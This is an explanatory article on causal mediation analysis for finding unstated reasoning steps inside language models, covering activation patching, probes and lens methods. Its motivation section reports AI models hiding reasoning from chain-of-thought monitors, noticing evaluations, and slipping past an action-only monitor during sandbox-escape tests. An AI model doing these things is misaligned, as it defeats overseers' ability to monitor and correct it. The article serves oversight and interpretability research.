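# Tracing an AI model's unwritten reasoning steps with causal mediation analysis

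## What it means for an answer to pass through an unwritten step

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for splitting the effect of one thing on another into the routes the effect takes. Researchers use it to test whether a language model's answer depended on an intermediate inference that the model never put into words. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a capable model continues with 8. A person who said 8 would almost certainly have thought of a spider first, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may have done something similar, but it could also have reached 8 another way, and the answer would look the same.

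An unwritten step is an intermediate inference that the model makes internally but states in neither its reasoning text nor its answer. We need to know where in a model such a step could be before we can say anything precise about it.

### From prompt to answer inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that treat text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the spider prompt has about eleven. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position.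 After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and chooses the next token from those scores. The vectors the model computes at each layer and position are called its activations.

Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, moves it only forwards in the text. The model can therefore work out facts about a web-spinning animal only at "spins" or later, and the result has to reach "is", the last position, where the model produces its answer. The layers also run in a fixed order, so if the model first infers "spider" and then looks up how many legs a spider has, "spider" must be present in some layer below the one that does the lookup. This means an unwritten step has a location, at least in principle, though a real model may spread it over many layers and positions or compute it more than once.

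A written step works differently. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, makes use of this. The model can write "the animal that spins webs is a spider" and then take the word back in from the text when it computes the number. Without a chain of thought, everything between the prompt and a one-token answer like 8 has to fit into a single pass through the layers. (Some experimental models avoid that limit by feeding vectors instead of words from one pass to the next.)

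### Held, used and mediating

People who say that a model "thought of a spider" may mean one of three things. They may mean that the model holds the information, so that someone can recover "spider" from its activations. They may mean that the information affects the answer, so that changing it alone would change the answer. Or they may mean that the prompt affects the answer through the information. For example, the prompt contains "spins webs", the model infers "spider" from it, and the model answers 8 because of that inference. A variable on such a route is called a mediator, and the bypass is every route from the input to the answer that avoids it. Information that mediates must also affect the answer, and information that affects the answer must be present in the model, but neither converse holds.

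A model could represent "spider" without using it to reach the answer 8. Its training text contains many sentences about web-spinning creatures with eight legs, from which it may have learned to associate "legs" and "spins webs" directly with 8. It would probably still compute "spider" at the word "webs", because "spider" often appears soon after "webs" in ordinary text, and computing it early helps the model predict that text. A researcher who trained a small classifier on the activations would find "spider" every time, but the model would still answer 8 if she erased it.

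A step can affect the answer without mediating the difference between two prompts. Suppose the model does use "spider", so that replacing it with "ant" inside the activations changes the answer from 8 to 6. (Anthropic's researchers have made a similar swap on the spider prompt itself.) Changing the prompt to "The number of wings on the animal that spins webs is" changes the answer from 8 to 0. "Spider" is the same in both runs, so it cannot have mediated this change, even though both answers depend on it. The change was mediated by whatever in the model represents "legs" in one case and "wings" in the other.

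Mediation is thus always relative to a comparison between two prompts. The clean prompt is the one whose answer we want to explain, and the counterfactual prompt differs from it in some chosen way. A test of "spider" needs a counterfactual prompt that points to an animal with a different number of legs, so that the answer changes. "The animal that makes honey" works because a bee has 6 legs. A prompt that pointed to a scorpion would not work, because a scorpion has 8 legs, the same as a spider.

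Even with a well-chosen pair of prompts, an edit can give a misleading result. Suppose a model's later layers respond to the animal only when its signal in the activations is stronger than 5, on some scale. On the spider prompt the signal has strength 2, and the answer comes from the memorised association. A researcher writes "ant" into the activations at strength 10, and the answer changes to 6. She has shown that information about the animal can affect the answer, but in the run she wanted to explain, none of the prompt's effect passed through it. The same worry applies to any experiment that pushes a model into a state it would not reach by itself.

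Mediation can also be partial. A model might have both the inference and the memorised association, each adding to the score for the answer "8". It then makes sense to ask how much of the effect went through "spider".

### Why overseers want to know

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and commonly have a second model watch the first. This depends on monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chains of thought are some of the best evidence available. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, found that monitors that read chains of thought outperform those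 that see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

All this relies on the reasoning being in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure called coverage, which is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. An unwritten step makes coverage incomplete. This is harmless in the spider example, but less so when an agent infers, without writing it down, that it is being tested and behaves well only for that reason.

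Here too, evidence for one of the three claims does not establish the others. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The 96% figure measures how often the model held this information, not whether its behavior depended on it. The difference matters because a model that suspects a test but would have acted the same way regardless is much less worrying than one whose good conduct depends on the suspicion.

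### How much models now do without writing

AISI published those findings on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. The institute had models answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model runs.

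A separate estimate gives a roughly similar result. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by a "50% time horizon", the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time with no chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide partly because the tests have become too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The same team had forecast, using data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as look-up puzzles in which each result is the key to the next look-up. The spider question is a very short puzzle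 of that type, with two look-ups.

It is hard to see how a model could solve a 40-minute problem in this way without intermediate results, so these scores are good evidence of long unwritten reasoning. But they do not show which steps the model took, and those steps may differ from the student's.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models get better at reasoning silently, without a chain of thought, as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is what a developer has after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so if the finding holds up, models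 can get better at silent reasoning without being trained specifically for it. Some changes of architecture also improved silent reasoning. Wang and colleagues call silent reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

Unwritten reasoning is also easier to miss when monitors see only what an agent does. AISI had models try to break out of sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor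 also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Can a model choose what to leave out?

A model might leave out a step because it doesn't need to write it. It might also do so deliberately, which would require some control over its reasoning text. In March 2026, the evidence suggested that models had reassuringly little of this control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. Asking a model to avoid such words is close to asking for an unwritten step, as in solving the spider question without writing "spider". Across 13 models, the share of reasoning texts that complied ranged from 0.1% to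 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score slightly. The test's main weakness, which OpenAI acknowledged, is that following a user's instruction about one's reasoning differs from hiding it for one's own purposes.

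In later, less reassuring tests, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. It found in December that recent models do this better than earlier ones but still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, which is consistent with the March result on long reasoning. AISI tested only models that were explicitly instructed to omit content, so its result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

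OpenAI's own studies report mixed effects on control from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A March study found that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small open model's control score by more than a factor of ten. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control. Both findings can be true, since the effect may well depend on what the training rewards, but developers can no longer count on further training to keep control low.

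By then OpenAI had already released a model, GPT-6 Astra, whose model card described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as The Stack, a technology news site, reported in September. Tomek Korbak, who is listed first on the March post, wrote that the trend left him "deeply worried" because OpenAI's safety strategy had no good substitute for reading chains of thought. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

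Researchers computed these capability and control scores without examining the model's activations. They compared what a model wrote with what it got right, and where the writing couldn't account for a correct answer, they could conclude that the model had done some unwritten computation. This method reveals very little about the spider prompt, because the model answered 8 without writing any steps. To learn more, someone has to name a step, find it in the activations and intervene on it, and the examples above show how such an intervention can mislead. Suppose we can name an unwritten step, such as "spider", and have a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that lead to different answers. Which experiments on the model, under which assumptions about how it works, would justify the claim that the difference between the answers passed through that step, wholly or in a stated part?

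## How mediation analysis splits an effect into direct and indirect parts

To find out how much of the difference between two answers passed through "spider", we have to consider the model's answer when it is given one prompt but an intermediate result from another. Causal mediation analysis has a notation for such combinations. Let a be the clean prompt, about the animal that spins webs, and a' the counterfactual prompt, about the animal that makes honey. Y is a number that summarizes the answer, here the model's score for "8" minus its score for "6". Suppose for now that the mediator, M, is a known activation that carries the animal's identity.

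M(a) is the value M takes when the model runs on the clean prompt, and Y(a) is the value of Y in that run. Y(a, M(a')) is the value Y would have if the model ran on the clean prompt but M had the value it takes on the counterfactual prompt. For example, the prompt mentions webs, but the activation that would normally carry "spider" carries "bee". Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual because one what-if question (what would M have been on the other prompt?) sits inside another (what would the answer then be?). Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a), because M keeps the value it would have had anyway.

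Two prompts and two values of M make four cases, and this table gives an invented number for each. A positive number means that the model is more likely to answer 8 than 6, and a negative number means the reverse.

| | M as on the spider prompt | M as on the bee prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else on the spider prompt | Y(a) = 4 | Y(a, M(a')) = −2 |
| Everything else on the bee prompt | Y(a', M(a)) = 2 | Y(a') = −3 |

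The effects are differences between these cells:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | 4 − (−3) = 7 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 4 − (−2) = 6 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| Interaction | total indirect − pure indirect | 6 − 5 = 1 |

Both indirect effects measure what M contributes to Y, but the rest of the model runs on a different prompt in each. For the pure indirect effect, we run the bee prompt and set only M to its spider value, which raises Y from −3 to 2, an effect of 5. For the total indirect effect, we run the spider prompt and set only M to its bee value, which lowers Y from 4 to −2, an effect of 6.

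The extra 1 is the interaction, which neither route produces alone. It is what remains of the total effect after we subtract the pure indirect and pure direct effects (7 − 5 − 1 = 1). If we count it as part of the indirect effect, 6/7 of the difference between the answers went through M, or about 86%. If we leave it out, the share is 5/7, or about 71%. I don't think any further fact about the model makes one of these the true share, so it is safer to report the three parts than a single percentage.

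An effect can consist entirely of interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then acts with it against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works. The total indirect effect equals the total effect, because blocking the protein's activation would remove all the benefit.

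Vancak and Sjölander (2025) describe other problems with percentages in *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat*. The mediated proportion can be negative or exceed one when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, it becomes unstable when the total effect is small, and it depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. The spider example shows this dependence on scale. A language model's scores are logarithmic, so we can convert Y into the probability of "8" given that the model outputs either "8" or "6". The four cells become roughly 98%, 12%, 88% and 5%. On this scale the pure and total indirect effects are 89% and 92% of the total effect, instead of 71% and 86%, though the model hasn't changed.

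### One name for two quantities

These definitions come from epidemiology and computer science. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined when researchers can separate an exposure's direct effects from its effects through an intermediate variable. They also introduced the labels "pure" and "total". Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, generalized the definitions to include nonlinear systems and extended them to effects along chosen paths through a larger graph.

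Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl called such effects "natural" because the mediator, here the aspirin dose, takes whatever value it would naturally have had under one treatment or the other, rather than a value an experimenter sets for everyone.

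The phrase "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl used it for the pure indirect effect, and Vancak and Sjölander still do. Andrews and Didelez (2021), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use it for the total indirect effect. So do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a paper on language models, which follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The natural indirect effect in the spider example could therefore be 5 or 6, depending on the definition, whereas the terms "pure indirect effect" and "total indirect effect" are unambiguous.

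They do depend on which prompt we choose to explain. If we take the bee prompt as the clean one and ask why the model prefers 6, the pure indirect effect is the change when we put "bee" into the spider run, −2 − 4 = −6, which is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its pure indirect effect minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, the reverse pure direct effect is 2 − 4 = −2, so the total effect is 5 − (−2) = 7.

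### Holding the mediator at a fixed value

The controlled direct effect is simpler because it involves no nested counterfactual. We choose a value m, set M to m in both runs, and compute the difference in output between the two prompts, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m). For the spider model, m could be the value that M takes on a prompt about an ant. The difference measures how much changing the prompt affects the output through paths other than M while M carries "ant".

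The controlled direct effect can depend heavily on m, the value at which we fix M. In the drug-and-protein example, it is zero if we keep the protein inactive and large if we keep it active. It also has no matching controlled indirect effect. We can block the route through M by fixing M, but as Pearl points out, we can't block a direct route by holding a variable constant. The natural definitions avoid this problem by changing the input that M responds to while everything else responds to the old input.

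VanderWeele connected the two approaches in a decomposition that *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out in nested counterfactuals. Its four parts are a controlled direct effect at some reference value m, a "reference interaction", a "mediated interaction" and the pure indirect effect. The first two add up to the pure direct effect, and the mediated interaction is the interaction in the table above. If we choose M(a') as the reference value, the reference interaction is zero, and the four parts are 1, 0, 1 and 5.

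### Why these effects are hard to measure in people

We can't fill in all four cells of the table for any one patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and we see only one outcome. A randomised trial can estimate the total effect by comparing the averages of two groups, but it leaves the mixed cells empty. To fill in Y(a, M(a')), a trial would have to give patients the drug while holding each one's aspirin intake at the level they would have chosen without the drug. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible.

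Researchers therefore estimate the missing average from other people. If A is the treatment a person actually received, the usual formula is

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a').

For each level of the mediator, the mediation formula takes the average outcome among treated people at that level and weights it by how common the level is among untreated people. This gives the right answer only if people with different mediator levels are otherwise comparable.

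A standard way to state that condition is sequential ignorability, which Lindmark, de Luna and Eriksson (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects*, adopt in a form due to Kosuke Imai and colleagues. It has two parts, both of which apply among people who share the same measured background X:

- {Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X. The treatment people receive is independent of how their mediator and outcome would respond.
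- Y(a', m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X. Among people with the same treatment, the mediator is independent of how the outcome would respond.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the conditions must hold for every combination of treatments and mediator levels. Randomising the treatment secures the first part but not the second, because it does not randomise the mediator. Lindmark and colleagues studied men who had had strokes, and asked how much of the effect of living alone on death or dependency three months later was mediated by stroke severity. A man who lives alone may get to hospital later. But if some of the men had an unrecorded heart condition that made their strokes more severe and their recovery worse, the analysis would attribute to stroke severity some of the harm that the heart condition did directly.

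Randomly assigning the mediator as well would remove this kind of confounding, which is enough to identify the controlled direct effect but not the natural effects. Robins and Greenland showed that when the exposure and the mediator interact to cause disease, a trial that randomises both the exposure and an intervention blocking the mediator's effects still cannot separate the direct from the indirect effect.

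The missing assumption is cross-world independence, Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a'). In Pearl's example, this means that how well patients would do on the drug with a given dose of aspirin is unrelated to how much aspirin they would take without the drug. The assumption therefore relates a world in which a patient takes the drug to one in which the same patient doesn't. Andrews and Didelez say it is impossible to verify, even in principle, without relying on other assumptions that are just as problematic.

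They also show how it can fail even when everything a researcher could check looks fine. Suppose knee surgery improves older people's quality of life, partly by letting them walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows the walking of people who haven't had surgery, but doesn't affect an artificial knee. In people who have had surgery, the gene causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life without slowing them down. Within either group, nothing confounds walking speed with quality of life. But the gene links a person's walking speed without surgery to the same person's quality of life with surgery.

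In one simulation with a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the true pure direct effect was −0.055, but the standard formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the simulated data were compatible with any value from −0.424 to 0.566. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because it comes from what the data leave undetermined, not from sampling error.

Statisticians still disagree about whether to accept the assumption. It follows from Pearl's model of causation, in which separate variables have independent sources of random variation, but not from the weaker models that Robins prefers. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions. Some researchers instead ask a different question, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes one such alternative, called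 separable effects. In this approach, the treatment has two components that an experimenter could in principle administer separately, and only one of them acts through the mediator.

### All four runs in a network

These obstacles largely disappear in a trained neural network. Its weights are fixed, and it computes the same activations and scores every time it runs on a given prompt, apart from small rounding differences. One run does not affect the next. Robins and Greenland argued that checking the cross-world assumption would require a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which a person goes through one condition, returns exactly to the starting state and then goes through the other. This is almost never possible with people, but it is possible with a network, and an experimenter can also set the network's mediator to any value.

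In the spider example, four runs of the model fill all four cells with numbers it actually produced. The first two runs use the spider prompt and the bee prompt, and the experimenter records Y and the activation M in each. The third run uses the bee prompt again, but the experimenter replaces M with the recorded spider value when the computation reaches it, then lets the model compute everything after that point as usual. The fourth run uses the spider prompt and replaces M with the recorded bee value.

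No one has to assume cross-world independence, because M(a') and the answer it leads to on the spider prompt are both available for the same model and the same pair of prompts. Confounding is no obstacle either. Earlier activations may influence both M and the answer, but the experimenter sets M directly and leaves those earlier activations as they were. (If the model samples a long text at random, chance comes back in, and researchers have to compare averages or distributions.)

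Interpretability researchers call this technique activation patching and do it in two directions. Restoring a clean value in the counterfactual run, often called "denoising", gives the pure indirect effect. Removing the clean value from the clean run, or "noising", gives the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this correspondence and note that noising is currently the default. With the invented numbers, the two directions would give 5 and 6, and both measurements would be correct. In real models, the difference can be large enough to change which parts look important.

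Restoring "spider" and removing it also support different claims. If restoring "spider" on the honey prompt moves the model's answer towards 8, then the activation can push the answer that way without the word "webs" in the prompt. Removal stays closer to the run we want to explain, because everything outside M starts in the state it had in that run. It shows how that run's output would have changed without "spider". To find out whether this particular 8 depended on "spider", I would start with removal, but restoring takes only one more run and is needed to find the interaction.

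### The first use on language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this framework to the internal components of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. At the time, most researchers either trained classifiers on a model's activations or tested its outputs. Vig and colleagues connected these two approaches by treating parts of the network as mediators between prompt and answer, using gender bias as their case study.

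One prompt that researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, measured as a proportional change, was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt but gave the mediator the value it had on the man prompt. Pearl calls this the pure indirect effect.

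Their mediators were neurons, which are single numbers within an activation, and attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions. They found that a few parts carried most of the effect. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear system. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this near match to the prompts being so similar, since they differed only in "she" or "he".

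The neuron results also show that a large indirect effect can reveal little about a model's reasoning. The strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer after them. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for a word before it processes the sentence. Replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is hardly different from editing the prompt, so a large effect there gives almost no information about what the model inferred.

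### What M stands for

We can compute the effect of any activation we can fully specify, such as the residual stream at "is" after a given layer, but this doesn't show whether the activation represents the step "spider". If M is the residual stream at "is" after the last layer, M alone determines the answer, so both indirect effects equal the total effect of 7 and the pure direct effect is zero. M mediates the whole effect under these definitions, but it would also do so in a model that had memorised "webs, legs, 8" and never represented a spider.

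The same mistake is harder to spot in the middle layers. Patching an activation M there could change the answer from 8 to 6 whether M carries "spider", "has eight legs", or only the fact that the prompt mentioned webs. The direct and indirect effects are calculated the same way whatever M carries, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Andrews and Didelez report a long-standing objection that, in people, no well-defined intervention produces Y(a, M(a')). In a network, the intervention is well defined and takes a line or two of code. But the resulting mixed run has "spider" in one place and honey everywhere else, so the earlier worry about unnatural states applies here too. The score of 2 is evidence about the original run only to the extent that the later layers treat "spider" in much the same way in both runs.

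M can also be too narrow. The model may hold "spider" at the word "webs" as well as at "is", and its later layers can read either copy. If M covers only the copy at "is", the other copy's contribution counts as part of the direct effect. A pure direct effect of 1 could therefore come from a memorised link between webs and the number 8, or from the inference we were trying to measure, using the copy outside M.

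## Turning an inference into a variable that can be measured

The formulas for direct and indirect effects apply to variables, so we first have to turn a statement like "the model inferred that the animal is a spider" into a variable. This requires a rule that takes the model's activations and returns a value for "which animal", and a way to write in a different value without disturbing the rest of the activation. A whole activation is easy to record and replace, but it contains much more information than which animal the model inferred, so researchers look for the part that represents the animal.

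### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. To find "spider", she collects prompts that imply various animals, records the activation h at one layer and position for each prompt, and labels it with the right animal. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are numbers that the training adjusts, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For any new activation, the probe returns a guess at the animal. Each row of W is also a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along the "spider" row, the more the probe favours "spider".

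High probe accuracy shows that the animal can be recovered from h, but later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that detects how common a word is. A "spider" probe could be responding to "webs".

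A flexible probe may compute the property on its own. If an activation encodes only "spins webs", a probe with several layers can learn that web-spinners are spiders. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

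To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they erase what the probe detects. For a yes-or-no probe with direction w, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

The fraction measures how far h extends along w, and the subtraction removes that component. If the answer changes, the erased direction probably mattered, though the erasure may have damaged other concepts too. We learn little if the answer stays the same, because the model may hold a second copy of "spider" or compute 8 another way.

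Researchers can also take the part of the spider activation that lies along the probe's directions and put it into the bee run, leaving the rest of that run's activation unchanged. This is activation patching with a narrower mediator, so the resulting change in the answer is a pure indirect effect. The main weakness is that the directions that best allow a probe to detect "spider" may not be the ones the model's later layers use.

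A detector can work well using information that plays no part in producing the behaviour it detects, whereas a mediator must help produce that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when it saw a trigger. The detector used a direction in the model's activations, calculated from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". It ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time.

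### What the probe learned and what the model holds

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, applied mediation analysis to the probing experiment itself. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on short programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text contained the program's instructions and the grid before and after the program ran, but none of the states in between. They then trained probes to recover the robot's position and direction in those unseen states.

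The rules of the grid affect the probe's accuracy by shaping the texts that the language model learns from, the labels that the probe learns from, and the labels used to test the probe. Only the first effect reflects what the language model learned. The obvious way to isolate it is to retrain the language model on a grid with different rules and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls, but retraining a large model would cost too much.

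Jin and Rinard instead kept the model and changed the probe's task. They invented rules that shuffle the meanings of the movement instructions, so that "turn right" might make the robot turn left. Then they trained and tested a second probe on the states that the same programs would produce under those rules. The mediated score is

acc(real, real) − acc(real, altered),

where the first word in each bracket gives the rules behind the model's training texts, and the second gives the rules behind the probe's labels. Both probes face the same sort of puzzle, but the model has had reason to represent only the real states. Jin and Rinard proved that a positive difference means the model's representations contributed something, provided that the altered rules are no harder for a probe to learn than the real ones.

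All the mediated scores were positive by the end of training, but raw accuracy was a poor guide to them. Training programs had six to ten instructions, so the training data fixed what the grid should look like after that many moves and left other lengths open. The largest probe was right about 51% of the time on the fixed states and about 58% of the time on the open ones. The mediated scores were higher on the fixed states, at about 15 percentage points, than on the open ones, at about 7. For the open states, then, a probe could do nearly as well on rules the model had never encountered.

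The outcome in this analysis is the probe's accuracy, so a positive result shows that the model holds the intermediate states but not whether it uses them. The method also needs a believable alternative world. Left and right are easy to swap in an invented language, but Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. A world where another animal spins webs is easier to imagine, but it would also change a lot of text besides the spider prompt.

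### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe can only look for concepts that someone has chosen and labelled. Lens methods take their labels from the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores, called the unembedding matrix W_U, and applies it to an earlier layer ℓ:

scores = W_U h_ℓ.

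This method converts one activation into a score for every token. It works if layer ℓ encodes information the same way as the last layer, which is roughly true near the end of the model and much less true in earlier layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, describes a test with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens decoded the middle layers into words such as "been" and "not", which could continue the sentence but have nothing to do with spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

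The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch between layers by multiplying h_ℓ by a matrix and adding a fixed vector before applying W_U. The matrix and vector are learned separately for each layer to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This objective makes the lens less suited to finding intermediate steps, because training penalizes it for giving "spider" when the model is about to output "eight".

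Anthropic's researchers compared the lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt led to the answer "red" through the unstated step "Mars". From 38% of the way through the model onwards, the tuned lens ranked "red" first and "Mars" lower, if "Mars" appeared at all. Of the lenses they tested, it was the best at predicting the next token and the worst at recovering intermediate concepts. If we used its readout as a mediator, we might find a large indirect effect only because we had measured the answer instead of the intermediate step.

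### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find directions in a model's activations that dispose it to say particular words, now or later. It begins with the effect of a small change. If we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final-layer vector at a later position t' changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

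The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each number in the final vector and one column for each number in the earlier one. Each entry is the rate at which its row's number changes as its column's number changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effects with its use in that prompt. On the spider prompt, a push towards "spider" might mostly raise the score for "8", because later layers are about to look up a number of legs. In a story about a cellar, the same push might make the model more likely to mention a spider. The J-lens averages over many texts, so that effects peculiar to one prompt mostly cancel out and the general disposition to say "spider" remains:

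J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The average E runs over prompts, starting positions t, and all positions t' from t onwards. Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten sequences were enough to outperform the other two lenses. They usually measured the effect on the next-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

The readout for an activation is then

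lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

From the inside out, J_ℓ converts the activation into the form used at the final layer, norm rescales it as the model does before producing output, W_U scores every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, which is that token's J-lens direction at layer ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation, so the strength of "spider" can be measured at every layer and position. In the Gemma test, "spiders" appeared in the readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, well before anything similar appeared in the logit lens. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. These scores show that the activation is of a kind that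 usually disposes the model to talk about spiders, but an intervention is still needed to show that the answer on this prompt depended on it.

### J-space

The top of a J-lens readout tends to be repetitive. Directions for related words overlap, so an activation that extends along "spider" will probably also score highly for "spiders" and "web". For a shorter inventory, the researchers approximate the activation as a sum of a few J-lens directions,

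h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

in which every strength a is zero or positive and k is usually at most 25. An algorithm called gradient pursuit searches for the directions and their strengths. J-space is the set of all vectors that can be written exactly as such a sum. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and whatever remains is its non-J-space component.

With k = 1, J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one for each token. With k = 2, it would also include the flat wedge between each pair of rays. *J-Space* describes the general case as a union of cones. This union is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two vectors that each need 25 directions may need 50.

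The limit on k is essential because a vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions. Without a limit, the J-lens directions could typically reproduce any activation exactly, and J-space would be the whole space. To estimate a reasonable limit, the researchers added directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions.

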